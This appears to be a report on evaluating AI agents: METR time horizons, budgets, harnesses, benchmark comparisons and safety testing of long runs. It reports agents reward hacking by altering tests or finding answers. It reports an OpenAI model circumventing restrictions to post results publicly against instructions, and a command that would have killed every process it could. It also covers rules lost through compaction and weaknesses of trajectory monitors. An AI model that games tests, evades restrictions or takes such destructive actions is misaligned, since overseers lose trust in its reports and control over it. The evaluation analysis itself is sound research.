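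p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

For a task as long as the horizon, t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. The odds of success, p / (1 − p), work out to (h/t)^β, so doubling the length of a task always lowers the odds by the same factor, whether from ten minutes to twenty or from ten hours to twenty. Setting p to 0.8 gives

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

If h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, the model should succeed on 82% of one-hour tasks and 30% of 48-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours. These values are close to those for Claude Opus 4.6 in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), which put the model's 50% horizon at 11 hours and 59 minutes.

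Similar tasks tend to give similar results, so METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 tasks then counts as much as four unrelated tasks. To estimate the horizon's uncertainty, METR repeats the fit many times on randomly drawn families, tasks and attempts.

A model's chance of success on a particular task can be far from 50%, even when the task is as long as the model's 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. According to METR, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts would therefore raise its pass@k mainly on the tasks with mixed results.

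### The gap between 50% and 80%

METR first gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. Under Ord's half-life model, where the risk of failure is the same for every minute of human work, the ratio would be 0.32. On METR's curve the ratio depends only on β. A ratio of 0.32 requires a β of about 1.2, and the figures for Opus 4.5 imply about 0.6. METR's curve therefore gives the model a lower success rate on short tasks, and a higher one on very long tasks, than a half-life curve through the same 50% point.

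Part of the difference comes from the method. Until March 2026, a mistake in METR's analysis made every curve too shallow. Correcting it generally raised the 80% horizons, and it cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

Agents sometimes fail tasks that take a person only a few minutes. The formula gives such failures almost no probability, so a few of them flatten the whole curve. To measure the effect, METR altered the results of Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine even though the altered results were strictly better, which is awkward for a measure of ability. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon rose from about a tenth to more than a fifth. Because failures on short tasks can lower the ratio this much, the low ratio for Opus 4.5 is weak evidence against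 the half-life model. The failures are real, though, and they matter to anyone who gives an agent hundreds of small jobs.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, objects to using the 50% horizon at all. He thinks the models' main problem is reliability, and that a model which fails half the time is not reliable. He would like to see figures for 95% or 99%. METR replies that a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, all of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. Since the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, METR expects the same at higher reliability levels. The similar rates are a reason to trust the trend, but users who need 99% reliability still have no measured figure.

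### How the first tasks ran out

The tasks behind the original time horizons mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The enlarged suite included longer tasks, but none over 30 hours. Estimating the task length at which a model succeeds half the time requires tasks on which it usually fails, and by February 2026 few of those were left. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that the confidence interval for its time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR warned that the estimate was as noisy as this range suggests.

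The suite has so few hard tasks that a handful can move the estimate by hours. About 15% of the suite is public, so a model might have seen those tasks in training. When METR left them out, most 50% horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all the drop came from leaving out RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning tasks in which the agent must optimise something. METR considers the scores legitimate because Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks and Opus 4.6 is unusually good at optimisation elsewhere too. Using other curves that fit the data about as well lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

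In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on these tasks. The model's 80% horizon was still within the reliable range. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reads it as four hours. Marcus similarly says that the tasks leave plenty of headroom if one demands 80% success.

Agents had already completed some projects much longer than any measured horizon. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR employee, mentions agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler, or ported a large game to another system. These projects would have taken people weeks or months, and the agents did them imperfectly but better than their horizons suggested. The employee doubted that METR could create enough similar tasks to measure the true horizons through the end of 2026. Like the port of Bun, these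 projects had unusually exact specifications, so they show how far an agent can get under favourable conditions.

### How to score cheating

Agents sometimes get a passing score without doing the task, for example by finding the expected answers or changing the test. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR searches for it with language models, keywords and manual checks. Several people then review the suspicious runs and decide whether to change their scores.

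How cheating is scored can affect the estimated horizon more than any choice of curve. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR got a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on the scoring method.

An invented example shows how the range can be so wide. A model makes ten attempts at a task, of which four succeed without cheating, four involve cheating, and two fail without cheating. Its success rate is 40% if the cheats count as failures, 67% if the tester discards them, and 80% if they count as successes. Compared with the first case, the odds of success are three times as high in the second and six times as high in the third. If the treatment of cheats changes the odds by the same factor at every task length, the horizon changes by that factor to the power of 1/β, so a shallower curve produces a larger change. With β = 0.6, tripling the odds makes the horizon about 6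 times as long, and a sixfold rise makes it about 20 times as long. METR's three figures are similarly spread, with the second about 6 times the first and the third at least 24 times the first.

Scoring an attempt as a failure when the model cheats makes most sense for someone who wants to know how often an agent will deliver the work, but it may understate what the model could do if it tried honestly. Discarding such attempts assumes the model would have done as well on them as on the others. That probably overstates its ability, because an agent has more reason to cheat on a task it can't solve. Scoring them as successes is reasonable only if the user would have accepted the shortcut.

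### The November 2026 update

On November 20, 2026, METR published new results for public models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) focus on abilities that could speed up AI research and development, and warn that these abilities are becoming harder to measure.

METR's update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by *MIT Technology Review*. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take people about a work week, and that the length of task frontier models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6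 months.

A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months becomes ten times as long in a year. News reports contrast this with a doubling time of four months on METR's original chart. However, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the first data set, from March 2025, had a doubling time of about seven months for the years 2019 to 2025. At that rate, the horizon would become about 3.3 times as long in a year.

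The new figures are roughly consistent with the older ones. Opus 4.6 came out in February with a horizon of about 12 hours, and GPT-6 Astra followed seven months later. At one doubling every 3.6 months, 12 hours would have grown to 46 in those seven months, which is close to a 40-hour week. This agreement is weak evidence, because the starting value could have been anywhere between 5 and 66 hours.

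#### Estimated human times

For the longest new tasks, METR relies on estimates of how long people would need, because paying several professionals to work on each task for weeks would be expensive and some of them wouldn't finish. But estimates are less accurate than measurements. In March, METR found that about 80% of individual human times were within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates were within a factor of four. A task estimated at 40 hours might actually take 10 hours or 160 hours.

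Errors in task lengths affect the horizon more than the doubling time. If every measured length is twice its true value, every horizon also doubles, but the doubling time stays the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), a LessWrong user, tested this with METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, including the uncertainty in human times and the attempts in which people failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant of the analysis. Counting the failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

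Errors that grow with task length don't cancel out in this way. Suppose the lengths of short tasks are right but METR overestimates week-long tasks by a factor of two. A true rise in the horizon from 5 hours to 20, or two doublings, would then look like a rise from 5 to 40, or three doublings. ErnestScribbler raises the related possibility that METR gave its longer tasks to stronger testers, and couldn't rule it out with the public data. Such errors matter more now that the lengths of the longest tasks depend on estimates.

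#### Tasks that need judgement

Models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. In one, they designed new AI evaluations, which METR's staff scored. Newsroom America reports that the staff considered none of them useful, though another account uses the milder term "borderline-useful". In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Sayash Kapoor, one of the researchers behind the NeurIPS experiment in the previous section, welcomed the more creative tasks and was not surprised by the results, which resemble his own. A week-long horizon on automatically checked tasks therefore does not predict how well a model will do in a week of open-ended research.

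### Objections to the tasks and the testers

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* criticises METR's first suite of tasks, from 2025, but much of the criticism also applies to later versions. Witkin's first complaint is that the tasks are unrealistic. A program can score all of them. The agent doesn't have to work with anyone else, rarely has to economise on a limited resource, and can usually recover from a single mistake. Nothing in its surroundings changes unless the agent changes it. METR itself published this list, and rated its tasks on 16 features that make work messy. On the messier half, no model had a success rate above 30%, and Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result.

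METR accepts most of this. It says its tasks are much cleaner than paid work, agents do worse on messy tasks, and their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. But it has found similar exponential growth in other fields, from different starting levels. The 30% ceiling also comes from models from early 2025 or before, so it shows that messiness lowers performance, but not how much it does so for current models.

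Witkin's second complaint is that the people who set the human times were far too small and biased a sample to represent software engineers in general. METR recruited 140 people for its main set of tasks, mostly through its employees' professional networks. The 97 of those tasks used in the first chart had 286 successful human attempts, or about three each.

Three friends of METR's staff may be much faster or slower than a typical engineer, and the measured noise confirms that people vary a lot. This is a serious problem for the absolute horizons. It matters less for the trend, because every model is compared with the same people. If they are 30% too fast, all the horizons are too short by the same proportion.

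METR also paid its testers by the hour, which Witkin finds bizarre in a test of speed. They earned $50 to $100 an hour, plus a bonus for success worth half the hourly rate times the average time testers spent on the task, and a bonus for the fastest tester worth twice that. At $75 an hour, on a task that took four hours on average, the bonuses were $150 and $300. Testers with a real chance of being the fastest had good reason to hurry, since taking an extra hour would earn them $75 but risk the $300. Those who knew they had no chance earned more by taking their time, so the pay may well have made some tasks look longer than they are.

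He also worries that models had seen the answers. About 34% of the tasks in the collection that METR drew on had public solutions. When METR left out its public tasks, most horizons hardly changed. That partly addresses the worry, but it doesn't rule out that a model learned from a solution to a similar problem.

### Success on OpenAI's own research tasks

OpenAI's researchers gave agents tasks in the course of their work, and the company's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the agents completed them on their own. Between March and October 2026, the estimated rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

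METR's formula can turn these rates into approximate horizons. The calculation below treats all tasks in a group as equally long, using the midpoint of each group's range on a logarithmic scale (2.8 hours for the first group and 5.7 hours for the second).

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
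| Implied 50% horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon for October is about an eighteenth of the 40-hour week that METR's update gives for recent models. Naam makes a similar comparison for the 80% horizon, which he puts at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and about nine minutes inside Google. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear or impossible requests and faulty tools. Estimates in the style of METR's chart are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. He concludes that such charts badly mislead people about what AI can do in real work, and that the gap is growing.

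He extrapolated his benchmark figures using a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. But the gap is too large for extrapolation error to explain all of it, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that models also fell short on Epoch AI's own work tasks.

METR's human times come from testers who are new to the project, while OpenAI's come from researchers who know their own systems. Naam notes that an expert in the field could be up to ten times as fast as the people METR timed. At that speed, a 40-hour METR task might take an insider four hours, and most of the gap between the two measures at 50% would disappear. At 80%, they would still differ by a factor of three or four.

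METR and OpenAI also define success differently. METR's tasks have a clear goal and an automatic test. OpenAI counts whether the agent finished without help. This can understate the agent's ability, because a researcher may step in when the request was vague or the plan has changed, even if the agent was doing well. It can also overstate the agent's ability. Work that looks complete may contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

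An agent that needs help can still save a researcher time, a benefit that the rate of unaided success doesn't measure. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that in an internal OpenAI survey, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the latest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024.

The growth rate depends on the level of reliability. In the table, the 50% horizon becomes 2.6 times as long in seven months, or one doubling every five months, which is somewhat slower than METR's 3.6 months. The 80% horizon grows by less than a third. This supports Naam, who found that OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts did. But OpenAI's two groups of tasks start at two hours, so an 80% horizon of 16 minutes is far outside the table's data, and small errors in the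 rates would change it a lot.

OpenAI also cautions that part of the improvement may come from researchers changing which tasks they delegate. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run its models. If researchers delegated only monitoring and code-writing tasks, and the share of monitoring rose from 20% to 50%, overall success would rise from 36% to 52% without any improvement in the agents. The success rate can also understate improvement if researchers give better agents harder work. OpenAI could separate changes in the agents from changes in the tasks by having each new model repeat a fixed sample of old tasks.

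## Setting and reporting an evaluation's budget

An agent's score also depends on how much work the evaluator lets it do. A tight token limit can end a run before the agent has finished, and a different harness can cause the same model to lose its earlier results. A score for a long or parallel run therefore reflects the model, the harness and the budget together. Unless all three are reported, readers can't tell whether a higher score means a better model.

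### What the evaluator has to decide

A token cap is easy to reproduce because it doesn't depend on prices or server speed. Evaluators still have to specify whether input tokens count, since they can far outnumber output tokens. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a cap of one million output tokens per attempt on a set of unsolved mathematics problems, with compaction when needed.

The right token cap depends on how long the tasks are. AISI studied 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cybersecurity tasks, and found that an agent's token use follows a power law in the time a human expert needs. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions and a one-week task billions, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. Going by these round numbers, doubling the human time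 multiplies the tokens by three or four. A cap that just covers one-hour tasks is about a thousandth of what one-week tasks need, so an agent could fail all the long tasks even if it has the skill to complete them.

A cost cap is closer to what customers care about, but the number of tokens it buys changes whenever prices do. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists input and output prices 20% below those of GPT-6 Astra. The same $300 therefore buys at least 25% more tokens, so a price cut alone could raise a score. A time cap suits work with a deadline. It favours systems that run many agents at once, and it penalises slow servers unless the clock stops while the agent waits.

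The evaluator also decides how many attempts to make at each task and how to score them. The score can be the success rate of single attempts, the share of tasks with at least one success among k attempts (pass@k), or the accuracy of one answer selected from several. If an answer is selected, the report should state the selection rule and identify any answer key or hidden tests the rule uses.

Tools can change the task, since a model with internet access may find a published solution. Retries and exclusions can change the score after the runs are over. Repeating an attempt that a server crash interrupted is reasonable, but repeating one because the result looks odd gives the model an extra chance. Evaluators can avoid this by writing the rules for retries and exclusions before they see any results.

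### One model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for the same model in two harnesses.

The standard harness is the same for every company's models. During a game, the model keeps only the notes it selects and loses access to the rest of its earlier reasoning. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long conversations.

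| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

Moving from low to maximum reasoning effort raised the score by 45 points in the standard harness but hardly changed it with the Provider Adapter, so an evaluator who used only the adapter would miss the effect. The best run in the standard harness was also the cheapest, probably because a model that understands a game early needs fewer turns to finish it.

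The 62.7% is the figure to use when comparing models from different companies, because all the models run under the same minimal conditions. The 99.9% is a better guide for a developer who will use OpenAI's context management. Many news reports compared that 99.9% with the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's launch coverage did the same. The like-for-like comparison is between 7.8% and 62.7%, which is still a large improvement.

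OpenAI had already criticized the standard harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a harness that retained GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and used compaction. That comparison changed both settings at once, as ARC Prize's did, so the published totals don't show how much each contributed. Running the games with only one setting enabled would separate their effects.

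Harnesses don't always matter this much. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a leaderboard for professional tasks, MiniMax M3.1 Flash passed 29.5% of tasks in both OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. The gap on ARC-AGI-3 is probably so large because the standard harness discards reasoning that the model needs later in the same game.

### Open problems at $300 each

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (September 2026) introduced a set of 68 conjectures, all open in August. Thomas Bloom chose them from his catalogue of Erdős problems as especially interesting and difficult. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 or 72 hours of working time, whichever comes first. A solution counts only if it passes a Lean proof checker.

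Of the first five models, only a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved anything. It disproved one conjecture for $218 and proved another for $247, scoring 2 out of 68 (3%). If the cap had been $200, all five models would have scored zero.

*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, explains that its $300 cap was misapplied because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices. The harness used GPT-5.6 Sol's prices instead, which were about half as high, so attempts that seemed to reach $300 had actually spent $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated every cost and excluded a third solution because it had cost $405. But the harness also shows the agent its remaining budget. After an attempt had actually spent $300, the harness still showed about $140 available, and the agent might have worked differently if it had seen the correct balance.

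Adamczewski and Bloom put the cost of the benchmark run at roughly $20,000, which is about what 68 attempts would have cost if the $300 cap on each attempt had worked. But 65 failed attempts cost $545 or more each, so the actual run must have cost about $37,000.

Epoch AI made further attempts with the same model, using larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the conjectures.

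| Erdős problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved conjecture. These figures don't show how the number of solved conjectures grows with spending, because the budget, the set-up and the number of attempts all varied. Much of the money also went to conjectures that Astra never solved, including 56 on which it failed 172 times in total. The costs of individual attempts are more useful. A cap of about $650 per attempt would have allowed at least one recorded solution to each of the five solved conjectures, although three of the five also needed some luck.

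Part of each budget goes to formalization rather than new mathematics. The proof that disproved the unit distance conjecture was 18 pages long in ordinary language, and a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines. The harness probably mattered less here than on ARC-AGI-3. Adamczewski and Bloom gave Astra sub-agents and an offline collection of papers, but on another set of open conjectures, neither addition had improved on a basic agent with few tools.

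The 3% applies only to the AI systems and budgets tested. By October 29, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved, many of them in OpenAI's October release of manuscripts. Future models may learn those solutions in training, so Epoch AI can compare those models only on the conjectures still open at their training cutoff.

### A simulated network attack

AISI tests cyber abilities on a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. According to AISI, a newer version of Mythos Preview later completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10.

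How far a model gets depends on its token budget. AISI plots completed steps against tokens, up to 100 million, on a logarithmic scale. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes curves that flatten early for older models such as GPT-4o and climb steeply after the first million tokens for the newest. AISI found a similar difference on a selection of its other cyber tasks, where agents solved about 8% of the tasks only with larger budgets. A small budget therefore limits new models more than old ones, which makes progress look slower than it is.

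In AISI's tests, extra tokens helped most when agents could check their own work, for example by running code, and made little difference when feedback was missing or late.

The number of runs behind the curves changes with the token budget, which can distort their shape. For Claude Opus 4.5 and two other models, AISI averaged 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five from there to 100 million. If those five happened to do better than the other ten, the curve would rise at 10 million tokens even if the extra budget had no effect.

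### When the score is still rising

If the score is still rising at the largest budget tested, that score is only a lower bound on what the system can do. Readers then learn much more from a curve of score against cost than from a single number. The evaluator can often draw this curve without extra runs by recording what each success cost and counting how many would have fitted under a smaller cap. Because of the pricing mistake, the Erdős run gives three points on such a curve, with no solutions at $200, two at $300 and three at $545.

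This shortcut assumes that an agent works the same way on a small budget as on a large one. An agent that knows it has $200 might try a quicker approach, so the evaluator should check a few points with separate runs. The resulting curve also can never fall, because any success under a low cap counts under every higher one. The last part of the rise may come from a single lucky run.

Extending the curve beyond the tested budgets is riskier. Suppose a system solves 20% of tasks with a million tokens, 30% with 10 million and 40% with 100 million. If the trend continues, it will solve 50% with a billion. But the curve may flatten, as it did for older models in AISI's test, if the system has already solved every task it can. The score could also jump soon after the largest tested budget if many of the remaining tasks need about 200 million tokens. One way to judge a forecast is to predict the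 score at the largest tested budget from the smaller ones and compare it with the actual score. Running a sample of the unsolved tasks with ten times the budget is better still.

The test can stop before the curve flattens. For ordinary work, a reasonable upper limit is what the customer would pay for the result. Adamczewski and Bloom estimate about $10,000 per solved conjecture at $300 per attempt, and suggest that this may be modest for an important open problem. A much lower limit makes sense for ARC-AGI-3, where human players cost ARC Prize only about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses.

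An evaluation of a dangerous ability should have a budget that matches what an attacker could afford. GPT-6 Astra's output costs $50 per million tokens, so 100 million output tokens would cost $5,000. A real run of that length would cost less because most of an agent's tokens are input, which is cheaper. Many criminal groups could pay several times that amount, and they could try more than once. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, five independent attempts have an 83% chance of at least one success, though in a real network a failed attempt might alert the defenders.

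### An unequal comparison

When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, it reported that the model scored 5.5 points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, at 5% of the cost. The test has 122 professional tasks, such as laying out a circuit board or extracting data from a company's annual report. Programs grade the work against hidden reference answers.

IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) lists two differences in how Astra and Fable were tested. Astra ran at its "xhigh" effort setting and Fable at its maximum. Astra's score covers all 122 tasks, while Fable's covers 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model was used.

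Snorkel AI's leaderboard gives GPT-6 Astra 73.1%. If OpenAI measured GPT-6.2 Astra's 5.2-point gain from that figure, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 78.3% and Fable 5.2 about 72.8%. Over all 122 tasks, Fable would score 67.4% with no credit for the nine missing tasks and 74.8% with full credit. GPT-6.2 Astra would then lead by between 3.5 and 10.9 points, so the exclusions alone can't explain its lead.

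Excluding these tasks is fair if the comparison is meant to measure how good Fable is, provided Astra's score excludes them too. But a customer would receive the fallback model's work on these tasks, and so should want a score that includes it.

The effort settings matter more for the claim about cost. Developers set their own scales, so "xhigh" at one company may not match "xhigh" at another, and the last step up can be expensive for what it adds. thezvi notes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable 5.2 leads another index, from Artificial Analysis, at its maximum setting but only ties with its rivals at xhigh. In most of OpenAI's graphs, thezvi sees similar top scores for the two companies' models but much lower prices for OpenAI's at any given score. Astra is therefore probably cheaper for the same quality of work, but the 5% applies to Fable at its most expensive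 setting. It would be fairer to run both models at several settings on the same 113 tasks and compare their costs at equal scores.

OpenAI also chose the measure that gives partial credit. The leaderboard's pass rate, which counts only fully completed tasks, can rank models differently. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 43.4% of the tasks and GPT-6 Astra passed 42.6%, a difference of one task, but Astra had the higher partial-credit score, at 73.1% to 71.6%.

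### How much ten runs can show

Long runs are expensive, so evaluators often make only a few, and the results are then very uncertain. Mythos Preview's first result on The Last Ones, 3 successes in 10, is a typical case. If p is the observed success rate and n the number of runs, the Wilson method gives the ends of a 95% confidence interval as

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

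with z = 1.96. For p = 0.3 and n = 10, this becomes

(0.3 + 0.192 ± 0.343) / 1.384

or about 11% to 60%. At the low end, an attacker with five independent attempts would succeed at least once about 43% of the time, and at the high end 99% of the time.

The newer version's 6 successes in 10 attempts give an interval of 31% to 83%, which overlaps a lot with the first. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them, a gap of three or more would appear by chance about 37% of the time. AISI takes the newer version's results as a sign that an update to the same model can meaningfully change its abilities. The newer version also completed the second cyber range, which was previously unsolved, in 3 of 10 attempts, and this is better evidence for AISI's view.

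Narrowing the interval takes many more runs. At a success rate near 30%, a margin of ten percentage points either way requires about 80 runs. Recording partial progress, as AISI does by counting steps, takes fewer resources. The average of 22 steps is more informative about the failed attempts than a record that they failed, though steps differ in difficulty and the last few may be the hardest.

Running one task more times also doesn't show how a model would do on other tasks. The Wilson interval for the Erdős score of 2 out of 68 is about 1% to 10%, but it assumes the 68 conjectures are a random sample from a larger collection of similar ones, and Bloom picked them by hand. The result of running Astra on the same 68 again is easier to predict. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 in all ten recorded attempts, each time for less than $300, so another run would very likely solve both.

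### Success every time

An attacker may need only one success, but a company that has an agent prepare its accounts needs every attempt to work. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, five independent attempts all succeed only 0.2% of the time. An evaluation can show this reliability directly by reporting the share of tasks on which every attempt succeeds.

OpenAI gives such a figure for GPT-6.2 Astra on AA-AnalystAgent, a test of work with real spreadsheets and reports. According to IBTimes UK, the model answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. If every question were equally hard, its single-attempt success rate would be 91%. But questions differ in difficulty, so the true rate could be anywhere from 62.5%, if the model always failed the remaining questions, to 92.5%, if it answered each of them correctly on four of the five attempts. Evaluators should therefore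 publish the single-attempt rate as well.

An average can also stay the same while the solved tasks change. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes an older test in which GPT-5 Pro attempted 48 very hard mathematics problems twice, once in the web app and once in Epoch AI's own harness. Each run solved six problems (13%), and together they solved eight, so only four (8%) were solved in both runs.

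### A reporting checklist

The checklist below covers GPT-6 Astra's benchmark run on FrontierMath Erdős. Its entries come from Adamczewski and Bloom's paper, except the interval and the estimate of the actual cost, which follow from the calculations above.

| What to report | GPT-6 Astra on FrontierMath Erdős |
|---|---|
| Model | Pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra |
| Tasks | 68 conjectures, all open in August 2026 |
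| Harness and tools | Inspect agent with sub-agents and memory; shell, Lean, algebra software and offline papers; no internet |
| Limits per attempt | $300 and 72 hours of working time |
| Budget shown to the agent | About half of its true spending, by mistake |
| Attempts and selection | One attempt per conjecture; success means a proof or disproof that passes the Lean checker |
| Human help during the run | None |
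| Exclusions | One solution, which cost $405 |
| Result | 2 of 68, or 3% (95% interval about 1% to 10%) |
| Result at other budgets | None at $200, three at $545 |
| Repeat attempts | Both solved conjectures solved again every time |
| Total cost | Reported as roughly $20,000; about $37,000 as actually run |

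## Testing the safety of long and parallel runs

An agent can complete its task and still delete files or publish something its user wanted to keep private. A score for completed tasks doesn't record such side effects, and a short safety test may end before they happen. OpenAI had this problem with the internal model that disproved the unit distance conjecture.

### What OpenAI's short tests missed

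In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the model had behaved badly during limited internal use, in ways the company's existing tests had not captured. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they reached a limit of their working environment, but this model often kept trying and sometimes got around restrictions meant to stop it.

In the NanoGPT speedrun, for example, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the model followed the contest's instructions and posted them publicly on GitHub. Earlier models had given up, but this one succeeded after about an hour, so a half-hour test would probably have missed the problem.

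OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long rollouts. Many of its safety controls judged one action at a time, blocking it or asking the user to approve it. Such controls can miss a harmful sequence of actions. For example, an agent might copy a customer list into a project folder and, an hour later, give an outside contractor access to that folder. Each action may be fine by itself, but together they disclose the list.

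OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from the failures it had seen. It trained the model to retain instructions and reports that the model then stayed aligned through longer rollouts. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory as it develops. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI then restored limited access.

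To check the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low-severity. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because OpenAI ran and graded the test itself and didn't publish the number of replays or the share of unwanted actions caught. The replays also covered only kinds of failure OpenAI already knew about, and the model didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour.

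One of the "low-severity" actions was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on its machine. It did no damage because it timed out. Evaluators should grade such actions on their potential damage as well as their actual damage.

Reviewing whole trajectories is also difficult. *HINTBench* (2026) tested how well models audit 596 agent trajectories for risks that arise without an attacker. The models were reasonably good at flagging risky trajectories but much worse at finding the step where the problem occurred. A monitor with this weakness can still pause a run in time, but the user may then have to search through hours of work to find what went wrong.

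### Instructions that have to last

A safety test should run the agent for as long as it runs in actual use, with the same harness. To test whether an instruction lasts, an evaluator can state a rule at the start, let the agent do ordinary work, and then make a request that conflicts with the rule. To interpret the result, the evaluator can compare it with a run where the agent gets the same request with the rule still in view, and another where it never gets the rule.

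Chen (2026) made these comparisons in *Governance Decay*, using seven models and rules such as a ban on emailing people outside the company. The models never broke a rule that was still in their context. After one compaction, they broke the rules in 30% of cases. They took the same actions in 47% of cases when they had been given no rule, so compaction removed nearly two thirds of the rules' effect.

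The violations happened mostly because the summary dropped the rule. Three AI judges checked whether the rule was still present in 81 compacted histories. The agents broke it in none of the 18 cases where it was present and in 40% of the 63 where it was missing. The violation rate also depended on which model wrote the summary. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of cases with its own summaries and in 53% with summaries by DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A model's safety result therefore may not apply in a harness that compacts differently.

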